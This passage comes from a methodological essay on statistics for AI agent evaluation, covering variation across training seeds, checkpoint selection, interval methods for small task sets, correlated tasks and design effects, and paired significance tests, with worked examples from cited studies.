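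The recommended number of runs also needs correcting. On the hardest questions, the ICC for GPT-4o fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues advise at least 32 runs for such tasks because the ICC stabilizes only then. But their formula for *b* doesn't subtract the leftover run noise, *w*/*K*, so it overestimates the ICC when there are few runs. This error alone would produce values of about 0.40, 0.35 and 0.33 for 4, 8 and 16 runs, close to the published 0.38, 0.34 and 0.32. Subtracting *w*/*K* removes most of the bias even with a few runs per question, although 26 questions are still too few for a precise estimate.

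## Repeated training runs

Chance affects training as well as test runs. For a small network, the training seed usually determines the initial weights, the order of the training tasks and the random actions the agent tries, so training with a different seed produces a different agent. A prompted agent with a fixed model, prompt and harness doesn't have this variation, because every run uses the same trained model.

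A language model starts fine-tuning from the same weights every time, but chance still affects training. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a model to locate items on a computer screen, in three runs from identical weights. The seed determined which 8,000 training prompts the model saw, their order, and how the model sampled its attempts.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured how much the training seed matters for small networks that look for a red ball in a grid world. Thirty networks with memory succeeded on 84.0% of test maps on average, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points across seeds. Thirty without memory averaged 58.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Reveron-Fonseca then tested every network three more times. Luck during the test explained 16% of the variance between training runs for the networks with memory and 37% for those without. The rest came from real differences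 between agents, which more test runs can't remove. Detecting a true gap of 5 points between the two kinds of network would take 43 training seeds with one test each, and still 36 with three tests each.

### What "±" refers to

Suppose someone tests one checkpoint five times, and also trains the same algorithm with five seeds and tests each result once.

| What was repeated | Scores | Mean ± standard deviation |
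|---|---|---|
| The test of one checkpoint | 61, 60, 62, 61, 61 | 61 ± 0.7 |
| The whole training run | 61, 48, 70, 55, 66 | 60 ± 8.7 |

A prompted agent reliably scores 57 on the same tasks. The first row is strong evidence that this checkpoint beats the prompted agent. The second row is weak evidence that the algorithm usually produces agents that do, because two of the five trained agents score below 57 and the average lead of 3 points is smaller than its standard error of 3.9.

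Papers sometimes use the variation across repeated tests of the same trained model to support a claim about the training method. *SOAR* (2026) compares two trained search agents, which averaged 41.9% and 37.1% when tested with four random seeds each. The standard deviations averaged at most about 0.2 points, and the paper concludes that the gains of its training method are "stable and consistent". These tests show that one trained model is better than the other, but they can't show how far apart two newly trained models would be.

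A table in *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines figures from different sources. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, the paper's smaller model succeeded in 90.1 ± 2.0% of tasks, against 86.7 ± 1.7% for the best earlier method. The first "±" covers three evaluations of a single checkpoint, so it doesn't measure variation between training runs. The second comes from another paper, and the caption doesn't state what it covers. The lead of 3.4 points might therefore depend on one lucky training run. The table gives no "±" for the prompted models, but the best of them scored only 60.3%, and a gap of about 30 points is much harder to explain by a lucky run.

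*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), which compares language-model methods with PPO and DreamerV3, avoids part of the problem. For its main results, it averages the three test episodes within each seed, then computes an interval from the ten averages. It notes that some intervals, such as those for Minesweeper, are computed from 30 separate episodes instead.

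### A released model is one training run

Language models also vary with the random seed used in their original training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of models with different seeds diverge partway through training. The predictions of larger models later converge again, but those of smaller models never do. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), eight language models were trained with the same recipe; five learned normally and three clearly failed.

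Outsiders can't repeat the training of GPT-4o, so an experiment with it supports a claim about GPT-4o, not about OpenAI's way of making models. That limit doesn't matter to people who only want to use the model. Repeated fine-tuning runs usually start from the same pretrained model, so the spread in their results doesn't include variation from pretraining.

### Two warnings from reinforcement learning

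Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten agents to control a simulated running robot, using the same algorithm and settings and changing only the random seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averaged curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a significance test averaged over all of training gave *p* = 0.0016.

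Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the paper shows one of them. The experiment therefore proves that comparing five runs per side can mislead, but not how often it does. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) describes a similar experiment and also notes that several known codebases contained a search for the best random seed. With a standard deviation of 8.7 points, the best of five training runs would score about 10 points above the average run.

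*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games with two to three hours of practice on each. Most earlier papers had used three or five training runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets from these runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Several published medians were far too high or too low, and one algorithm may be better than another that had appeared to outperform it. Estimating the median reasonably precisely took 50 to 100 runs.

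Few researchers can afford that many, so they recommend three tools that get more out of a handful of runs.

### The three tools on a small table

An algorithm might train a separate agent for each of three games, with four seeds per game. A score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches a typical person.

| Game | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
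| Boat | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Cards | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 1.9 |

The overall mean is 0.90, mostly because of one unusually high-scoring run of Cards. The median of the three game means is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if every run of Maze had scored zero.

The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. Sorted, the 12 scores are 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 4.9. Dropping the lowest three and the highest three leaves six, which average 0.58. If the score of 4.9 had been 1.1, the ordinary mean would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.58, but the interquartile mean wouldn't have changed.

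A performance profile shows the share of runs that score above each possible level:

| Level | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs above it | 92% | 83% | 58% | 33% | 8% |

Plotting the share of runs that score above each level as a curve makes weak runs and outliers visible. If one agent's curve is higher everywhere, that agent did better at every level. Curves often cross, for example when one agent has more excellent runs and also more failures.

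The stratified bootstrap gives an interval for the interquartile mean. For each game, a program draws four scores at random from the four in that game's row, and it may draw the same score more than once. One such draw could be 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for Maze, 0.0, 0.0, 0.6 and 0.7 for Boat, and 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for Cards. The interquartile mean of this new table is 0.50. The program repeats this thousands of times and discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining results give an interval from about 0.45 to 0.67.

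The interval accounts for random variation between training runs on these three games, but not for the choice of games. It is probably also too narrow. In the Atari data, such intervals worked well with ten runs per game but contained the true value too rarely with three runs.

Each game in the Atari benchmark has its own trained agents, but one fine-tuned language model usually attempts all the tasks, so a bad training run can lower its score on every one. For language models, the program should therefore draw whole columns of the table, which keeps the scores from one training run together.

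### Seed variation in trained language models

Several studies repeated the reinforcement learning runs for a language model. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write programs, *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained them to solve mathematics problems, and *DAGent* (2026) trained them to research difficult questions. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trained agents that can respond while information is still arriving. Sahu and Pandey's *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) corrected specific mistakes of an agent that operates websites, using a mix of reinforcement learning and imitation.

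| Study | Model size (weights) | Training runs | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | 3 | Up to 0.5 points |
| | 7 billion | 3 | About 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 and 7 billion | 3 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| *DAGent* | 8 billion | 3 | Below 1.6 |
| *Never Stop Thinking* | 8 billion | 3 | 5 to 12 |
| Sahu and Pandey, hardest click | 35 billion | 5 | 35 |

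The typical spread between runs may be larger than these small figures, because researchers often publish such checks to show that their method is reliable. Averaging over several benchmarks also hides some of the variation. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three runs of one algorithm averaged 49.5% to 50.2% over six mathematics tests, but their scores on one of the tests ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%.

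Even a small spread between seeds can reverse a narrow lead. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared a new training method with GRPO on competition mathematics. On single attempts, the new method led by 8.6% to 7.6% with the main experiment's seed, but trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points with the other two. It led with all three seeds when a problem counted as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeded.

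Sahu and Pandey withdrew a claim after repeating their training with five seeds. Before training, their agent never clicked a filter for remote jobs on a copy of a job site. In an earlier draft, it still failed 14 times out of 14 after training, and they concluded that training couldn't fix this mistake. The agents trained with the five seeds clicked correctly on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the test screens.

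In a larger experiment, Sahu and Pandey collected three new sets of training data and trained with eight seeds on each. On the hardest task, the choice of data explained 48% of the variance and the seed at most 10%. Much of the rest was unexplained variation between runs, and one configuration scored 5% the first time and 86% when they retrained it. Three data sets are too few for a precise estimate, but a study that changes only the seed can miss much of the variation. If users would collect their own training data, each repeated run should use new data as well as a new seed.

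Sahu and Pandey also calculate that, when training is as erratic as theirs was on the hardest tasks, a gain of 7.7 points from a single run would have the wrong sign at least a third of the time. With a standard deviation of 1 point, this would almost never happen.

Some training methods either work or collapse, depending on the random seed. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) also trained a language-model agent to predict its next observation. With an 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs collapsed, and the third gave the study's best result for this added prediction task.

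An average is a poor summary of such results. On Sahu and Pandey's hardest task, about four of the ten runs scored near 9% and the others near 80%. They report an interquartile mean of 56%, but no run scored close to that. Listing all ten scores, or plotting a performance profile, is more informative.

Three runs may also be too few to measure how unstable a method is. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but the 95% interval for the true standard deviation was 2.3 to 27.7 points.

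### Choosing a checkpoint

One training run produces many checkpoints, and reporting the one with the best test score inflates the result, just as reporting the best prompt does. Neighboring checkpoints resemble each other, so choosing among fifty of them tends to inflate the score less than choosing among fifty unrelated prompts. The effect can still be as large as many reported improvements. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.0 points over a checkpoint at a fixed training budget. Scores chosen this way can also come from different checkpoints, in which case no single agent achieved all of them.

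On Atari 100k, the choice of scoring rule reversed the ranking of two algorithms, CURL and DER. CURL's published results relied on maximum scores, while DER's came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, it did far better than CURL's published result, and they found strong evidence that DER was the better algorithm.

Using the last checkpoint avoids this bias, but training may stop when performance is low. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) compared several selection rules in 12 cases for each of three training sets. The last checkpoint did best in only two or three of the 12 cases per training set. Choosing by reward on validation tasks didn't always help, and it never did best with one of the training sets. For fine-tuning on demonstrations, *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection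 Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found no clear gain over keeping the last checkpoint.

Any of these rules is fair if researchers set it in advance and don't use the final test to choose the checkpoint. *GCPO* (2026) used the same training step for every method and seed on a given task, such as step 250 in mathematics. This is simple, though an early step favors methods that learn quickly. *PragReST* (2026) chose the checkpoint on a separate set of questions that did not overlap with the test. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) had only one set of questions, so it split the set in half at random 200 times, each time choosing a checkpoint on one half and scoring it on the other.

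### What each claim needs

| Claim | What to repeat | What "±" should cover |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint beats this prompted agent | Tests of both agents | Tasks and test runs |
| This training method usually beats this prompted agent | Whole training runs, each with the same rule for choosing a checkpoint | Training runs, with one average score per run |
| The best of five training runs beats this prompted agent | Whole sets of five, with the winner chosen on validation tasks | Sets of five |
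| One way of making language models beats another | Pretraining as well | Pretraining runs, which outsiders usually can't repeat |

A company can legitimately make the third claim if it will train five agents and keep the best, because much of the difference between training runs is real. The cost of the trained agent must then include the cost of training all five.

Someone with only one training run should make only the first claim, not a claim about the method. They can still make a rough guess about the method if similar projects have published how much their scores vary across training runs. If the standard deviation across runs is 1 point, the 95% interval around a single run's score is about ±2 points. If it is 5 points, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports for its own runs, the interval is about ±10 points. A 6-point lead over a prompted agent would be good evidence for the method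 in the first case but not in the second. The borrowed standard deviation has to come from separate training runs, and *What Broke & Why* warns that variation between the checkpoints of one run is no substitute.

A second training run is worth doing even though two scores can't give a useful standard deviation, because a large disagreement between them would reveal a serious problem. Agreement is less informative. If three runs in ten fail, as Sahu and Pandey estimate for their hardest task, two runs will both succeed 49% of the time, and five will all succeed 17% of the time.

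## Uncertainty when there are few tasks

Repeated test runs and training runs can't make up for a shortage of tasks. The interval around a score should show how uncertain the score is, but the usual one, the estimate ± 1.96 standard errors, often doesn't when there are few tasks. Suppose an agent solves 5 of 5 tasks. The standard error is √(1 × 0 / 5) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet an agent with a true success rate of 80% would solve all five tasks about one time in three.

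The standard interval can also extend above 100%. For an agent that solves 19 of 20 tasks, it is 85% to 105%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both problems in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

Both come from estimating the noise from the observed score. A score near 0% or 100% makes the noise look smaller than it probably is.

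### Two better intervals

The Wilson interval avoids this by considering every possible true success rate *p* and using the noise that *p* itself would produce. It keeps each *p* that lies close enough to the observed score *s*:

|*s* − *p*| ≤ *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for *p* gives the two limits:

[ *s* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √( *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

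For 5 successes in 5 tasks, the middle of the interval is 1.384 / 1.768, or 78.3%, and the interval extends 0.384 / 1.768, or 21.7 points, on each side. It runs from 57% to 100%. For 12 successes in 20 tasks, the middle is 58.4% and the interval extends 19.7 points on each side, so it runs from 39% to 78%.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) explains that the middle of the interval is the score the agent would have if it had attempted almost four more tasks and solved half of them. These extra tasks matter a lot when there are only five real tasks, but hardly at all when there are 500.

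The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, a distribution describing beliefs about the success rate before the test. The usual neutral prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, the updated distribution after *a* successes and *b* failures, called the posterior, is Beta(1 + *a*, 1 + *b*). Its height at a success rate *p* is proportional to *p*ᵃ(1 − *p*)ᵇ. The interval contains the middle 95% of the posterior.

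After five successes the posterior is Beta(6, 1), so the probability that the rate is below *p* is *p*⁶. Setting *p*⁶ to 0.025 and then to 0.975 gives limits of 54% and 99.6%. For 12 successes out of 20, the posterior is Beta(13, 9), and statistical software gives limits of 38% and 78%.

| Method | 5 of 5 | 12 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% to 100% | 39% to 81% |
| Wilson | 57% to 100% | 39% to 78% |
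| Beta posterior | 54% to 99.6% | 38% to 78% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 48% to 100% | 36% to 81% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval, in the last row, never contains the true rate less often than promised, but it is usually wider than necessary.

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals mean different things even when their numbers agree. If the prior is reasonable, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in the Bayesian interval. For the Wilson interval, the 95% refers to how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate over many studies. The Bayesian interval never reaches 100%, so it always misses the true rate of an agent that can't fail.

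### How often the intervals are right

Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which an interval contains the true value. It can be calculated exactly for pass-or-fail tasks. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 90% solves all 20 randomly drawn tasks in 12% of studies. In those studies, the standard interval has zero width and doesn't contain the true rate.

| Tasks | True success rate | Coverage, standard interval | Coverage, Wilson interval |
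|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 96% | 96% |
| 20 | 90% | 88% | 96% |
| 100 | 50% | 94% | 94% |
| 100 | 98% | 87% | 95% |

Bowyer and colleagues measured average coverage by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every size.

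The test favored the Bayesian interval because the true rates were drawn from its own prior, which makes its average coverage exactly right. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its good result is more convincing. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of true rates, and the Bayesian interval generally did no worse than the standard one. Anglin also tested intervals at fixed rates between 50% and 95%, with 10 to 250 items, and found the standard interval and the simplest bootstrap the least accurate.

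Miller (2024) argues for the standard method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treating the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool. The average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, whatever the individual results look like, according to the central limit theorem. The same simple formula therefore works for partial credit, rewards and differences between models, while the Wilson formula works only for pass-or-fail results.

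Both sides agree that scores need intervals and that the standard interval is fine with thousands of independent questions. For 600 successes in 1,000, the standard and Wilson intervals differ by less than 0.1 percentage points at each end. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, so much of the dispute concerns tests smaller than that. Agent benchmarks are often that small because each task takes a lot of work to build and run.

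Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no exact number of questions above which the standard interval becomes safe. The coverage figures above support that decision, since 100 tasks are enough for an agent that succeeds half the time but too few for one that almost always succeeds. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, so there is little reason to use the standard interval for a pass-or-fail score.

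Bootstrap intervals are also unreliable when there are few tasks. If an agent succeeds on all five tasks, every resample contains five successes, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests with fewer than 100 items and found that nearly all versions of the bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow. Arawjo strongly advises against using them at that size and recommends Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail scores. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

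### Attempts are not tasks

Counting several attempts at one task as separate tasks is another case of pseudoreplication, and the Wilson and Bayesian formulas don't correct for it. If an agent solves 5 of 5 attempts at a single task, that is almost no evidence about how it would do on other tasks, but the Wilson formula would still give an interval of 57% to 100%.

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, gave small language models five attempts at each of 15 tasks, such as cleaning public-transport timetables. They computed intervals with a bootstrap that resampled whole tasks, each with all five of its attempts. They report that intervals over single attempts, which they don't use, are typically about 1.5 times narrower. The next table compares their intervals for four sizes of Qwen 3.5 with Wilson intervals that wrongly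 treat the 75 attempts as 75 tasks.

| Model size (weights) | Success rate | Resampling whole tasks | Wilson on 75 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 10.7% | 0% to 24% | 6% to 20% |
| 4 billion | 77.3% | 57% to 93% | 67% to 85% |
| 9 billion | 80.0% | 63% to 93% | 70% to 87% |
| 27 billion | 98.7% | 96% to 100% | 93% to 99.8% |

For the first three models, the interval over attempts is too narrow by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. For the largest model, resampling whole tasks gives the narrower interval, but that interval is also too narrow. The model solved 14 tasks in all five attempts and the other in four, so every resample gives a success rate near 100%. Even if it had solved all 15 tasks every time, a Wilson interval that counts each task once would extend down to 80%. The smallest model's interval includes a success rate of 0%, which is impossible because the model succeeded in eight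 attempts.

The error can be much larger when more attempts share the same conditions. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) studied how language models reason about opponents in games, using repeated trials that shared a prompt, a game and a history of earlier moves. It reports that resampling whole groups of trials gave wider intervals than Wilson intervals over trials, by a median of 4.1 times for single models and by 7.6 times for all models pooled.

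### Tasks that share a source

Different tasks can also be related. Ten software issues from one repository share its code and conventions, and ten levels of one game share its rules. An agent that handles one will probably handle the others.

Suppose a source supplies *m* tasks, each result has variance *v*, and any two results from the source have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains *m* terms of *v* and *m*(*m* − 1) terms of ρ*v*. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of their average:

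(*v* / *m*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance for independent tasks. The second, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is the design effect, which multiplies the standard error by its square root. Here ρ is the intraclass correlation for tasks within a source, rather than for runs within a task as before. The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, so sharing a source doesn't change the standard error, and *m* when ρ is 1, so the whole source counts as a single task.

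As with the correlated forecasts, dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tasks. For example, Miller examined a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. The standard error that allowed for the grouping was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which means a design effect of 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. The 2,500 questions were therefore equivalent to about 700 independent ones. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the ratio of the two standard errors was 3.05.

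Miller's calculation doesn't need ρ. It adds a correction to the ordinary standard error, SE:

√( SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*) )

The sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions from the same group, *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are their scores, and *s̄* is the overall average. If questions in a group tend to be right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

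This correction works well only with many groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small grouped tests and found that intervals based on it contained the true value too rarely, as did intervals from methods that ignored the groups. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at all sizes. They generated the data from that same model, though, so it may do less well on real groups.

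The design effect also applies to repeated attempts, with each task treated as a source. The results of the 4-billion-weight Qwen model imply a ρ of about 0.7, so the design effect for five attempts per task is 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8. The 75 attempts are therefore worth about 20 independent results. Anglin found that accurate intervals require both this smaller number and a multiplier that reflects how few groups there are. With 15 tasks, the multiplier is 2.14 instead of 1.96. Using 20 and 2.14 in the Wilson formula gives an interval of 53% to 91%, close to the one from resampling whole tasks.

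### One hundred problems from ten templates

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used GSM-Symbolic to measure the effect of shared sources. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems made by putting different names and numbers into templates. Qiu had a small model answer 20 problems from each of 250 templates, then drew 100 problems at a time in four ways and compared each sample's score with the score on the full set.

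| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary 95% interval | Coverage, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval is about as wide with ten templates as with a hundred, but with ten it misses the true score almost half the time. Two agents tested on different sets of ten templates could easily differ by ten points by chance.

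The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74. With ten problems per template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The standard deviation should then grow by a factor of √7.7, or 2.8, but it grew by a factor of 3.5. The difference arises because the baseline sample of 100 templates contains 40% of all the templates in the set, so its score stays unusually close to the score on the full set. When Qiu allowed for this, the predicted factor was 3.49, and the factor measured on new questions was 3.52.

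More problems from the same templates would hardly help. Qiu calculates that going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%. A set of 100 problems should therefore cover as many templates as possible.

Tasks from the same repository are less correlated than tasks from the same template. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between issues from the same repository was only about 0.037 for a typical agent. Even so, taking 40 issues from two repositories instead of at random from the whole benchmark raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points. That made the score about as precise as one from 26 random issues.

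### When earlier data can repair the interval

If the tasks already come from only a few sources, researchers can estimate ρ from other data and widen the interval by the square root of the design effect. For ten templates, the ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points. Multiplying it by 2.77, the square root of the design effect, gives 9.4, close to the real standard deviation of 9.2. In Qiu's tests on the more concentrated sets, widening the intervals this way brought coverage for single attempts to between 93% and 98%.

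When a test has few sources, resampling them gives unreliable intervals, because they contain too little information about how much sources differ. Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench issues from eight, four, two or one repository and computed intervals by resampling whole repositories. These intervals contained the true score 91%, 82%, 53% and 0% of the time, respectively. With one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has zero width. Intervals widened using a ρ from earlier agents' results contained the true score 94% to 95% of the time when the issues came from one or two repositories.

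The repair depends on good earlier data. On GSM-Symbolic, predictions of how much the standard deviation would grow were off by up to 38% when the pilot study used six original questions, but most errors were within about 16% when it used 15 or more. On SWE-bench, the published results of three earlier agents were enough to plan the test of a typical new one. The pilot also has to use different sources from the final test. In Qiu's first analysis, several templates came from the same original question, so the pilot and the final test shared sources, which made one of the corrections look better than it was.

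Even with a good pilot, widening the intervals did not correct coverage for every measure. For pass@16, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, coverage was still only 76% with ten templates. ρ also varies between agents, ranging from 0.007 to 0.073 for the middle 90% of entries on SWE-bench. When comparing a prompted agent with a trained one, it is safer to estimate ρ separately for each, particularly if the training covered only some of the sources.

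### WordPolo: 36% or 18%?

The word game in *WordPolo* (McDonald and Emami, 2026) provides a check on real data. Players have 100 guesses to find a secret word, and after each guess they learn how close it is in meaning. McDonald and Emami ran four language models on all 1,500 puzzles and compared them with reasoning models and people on a subset of 50.

| Player | 50 puzzles | 95% Wilson interval | 1,500 puzzles | 95% Wilson interval |
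|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42% | 29% to 56% | 35% | 33% to 37% |
| Qwen 3 without reasoning | 36% | 24% to 50% | 18% | 16% to 20% |
| Llama 4 | 16% | 8% to 29% | 16% | 14% to 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6% | 2% to 16% | 4% | 3% to 5% |
| Simple rule-based player | 50% | 37% to 63% | 39% | 37% to 41% |

Qwen leads Llama by 20 points on the subset but by 2 on the full set. Qwen's intervals for the two sets don't overlap, although the Wilson formula is a good choice for 50 puzzles.

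Luck alone is an unlikely explanation. If Qwen's true rate is 18% and the 50 puzzles were a random sample, it would solve 18 or more in about one of every 500 such samples. With five players in the table, the chance that at least one would get such an unusual score is somewhat higher, but still small.

But McDonald and Emami picked the puzzles by hand rather than at random, ten each from people, organisms, places, objects and abstract concepts. Words such as "teacher", "panda" and "piano" may be easier to find than a typical word in the full set. GPT-4.1 and the rule-based player also did better on the subset, by 7 and 11 points. That suggests the subset is somewhat easier in general, but Llama did equally well on both sets, so a general difference in difficulty can't explain why Qwen's rate doubled.

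Some of the example words may suit Qwen in particular. With different example words in the prompt, it solved 30% of the same 50 puzzles, still well above 18%. Lucky guesses are therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, though the new prompt could also have changed Qwen's ability. The most plausible explanation is a mixture of easier puzzles, a good match between the original words and Qwen, and some luck. Running Qwen several more times on these 50 puzzles, and on several random sets of 50, would separate these causes.

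McDonald and Emami call the subset generally representative because, for three of the four language models, the full-set score falls within the model's interval from the subset. This is a weak test because an interval as wide as GPT-4.1's (27 points) would include the full-set score even if the subset were considerably easier than the full set.

The choice of puzzles also affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that reasoning can hurt. Qwen solved 36% of the 50 puzzles without reasoning and 12% with it. The result holds for these puzzles, but the gap could be much smaller on all 1,500, because Qwen without reasoning does far worse on the full set and nobody ran Qwen with reasoning on it.

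### Tasks that don't represent the intended use

An interval applies to the pool of tasks from which the sample was randomly drawn. If that pool differs from the work the agent will do, sampling more tasks from it makes the estimate for the pool more precise but doesn't correct for the difference.

Suppose an agent solves 80% of short tasks and 20% of long ones. Short tasks make up 90% of a benchmark but only half of a company's work. The agent will score about 74% on the benchmark but solve only 50% of the company's tasks. With 2,000 benchmark tasks, the interval would run from 72% to 76%, far above the company's 50%.

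Researchers can correct this problem statistically if they recorded the length of each task. Averaging the success rates on short and long tasks with equal weight gives 50%. However, the corrected score can be imprecise when the task set is small. With 18 short tasks and two long ones, half of the score depends on the two long tasks, and the score's standard error is about 15 points.

Choosing the mix of subjects and difficulty levels in advance works better. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qiu found that the ordinary interval contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix varied between samples, but 99% of the time when it was fixed. The mix still has to match the intended use.

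No formula can make up for kinds of tasks that a test leaves out. Qiu took 40 SWE-bench issues from a single repository, and only three of the 12 repositories had enough issues for this. The other nine could never appear in the sample, so no weighting could make it represent the whole benchmark. Researchers would have to add tasks from those nine or limit their claim to the repositories they tested.

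The 15 data-engineering tasks are similarly limited because García-Carrasco and colleagues took them from their own project on urban transport data. They present their intervals as descriptions of this task set. The study is evidence that small models can handle some data work, but a hospital that wants an agent to clean patient records would need tasks from its own records to estimate how often the models would succeed.

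## Testing a difference and planning the sample size

Two agents can differ even when the intervals around their scores overlap, so separate intervals don't settle which agent is better. Readers often take overlap to mean that the agents don't differ, and *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for biologists, lists this among the common misreadings of intervals.

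Suppose a prompted agent solves 50% of 200 tasks and a trained agent solves 60% of 200 other tasks. Their 95% intervals, 43% to 57% and 53% to 67%, overlap. But the standard error of the difference is √(3.54² + 3.46²), or 4.95 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 19.7 points and excludes zero.

Checking for overlap is too strict because it adds the two margins of error, as if both scores were off by their full margin in opposite directions, which rarely happens when the errors are independent. *Contrasting Diversity Values* (MacGregor-Fors and Payton, 2013) reports that if two agents are equally good and have similar standard errors, there is less than a 1% chance that their 95% intervals won't overlap. In the paper's simulations, checking 84% intervals for overlap came close to a test with a 5% error rate. That helps when a chart shows only intervals,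 but it assumes the scores are independent, and the scores of two agents tested on the same tasks aren't.

### McNemar's test

Some tasks are hard for almost any agent, so two agents tend to succeed and fail together. An easy set of tasks raises both scores, and taking the difference task by task cancels that luck. If the scores have standard errors SE_A and SE_B and a correlation of ρ across tasks, Miller gives the standard error of the paired difference as

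√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, the same effect as doubling the number of tasks. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) made 40 comparisons among five open models and found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Those models were all about the same size. The strengths of a prompted agent and a trained one may differ more, and pairing would then help less.

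For pass-or-fail tasks, the results fit into a 2 × 2 table. In this example, both agents attempt the same 40 tasks once.

| | Prompted agent succeeds | Prompted agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained agent succeeds** | 16 | 10 |
| **Trained agent fails** | 2 | 12 |

The trained agent solves 65% of the tasks and the prompted agent 45%. On 28 tasks they had the same result, which is no evidence about which is better. They disagreed on the other 12. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favor one agent as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2:

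*p* = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² = 0.039

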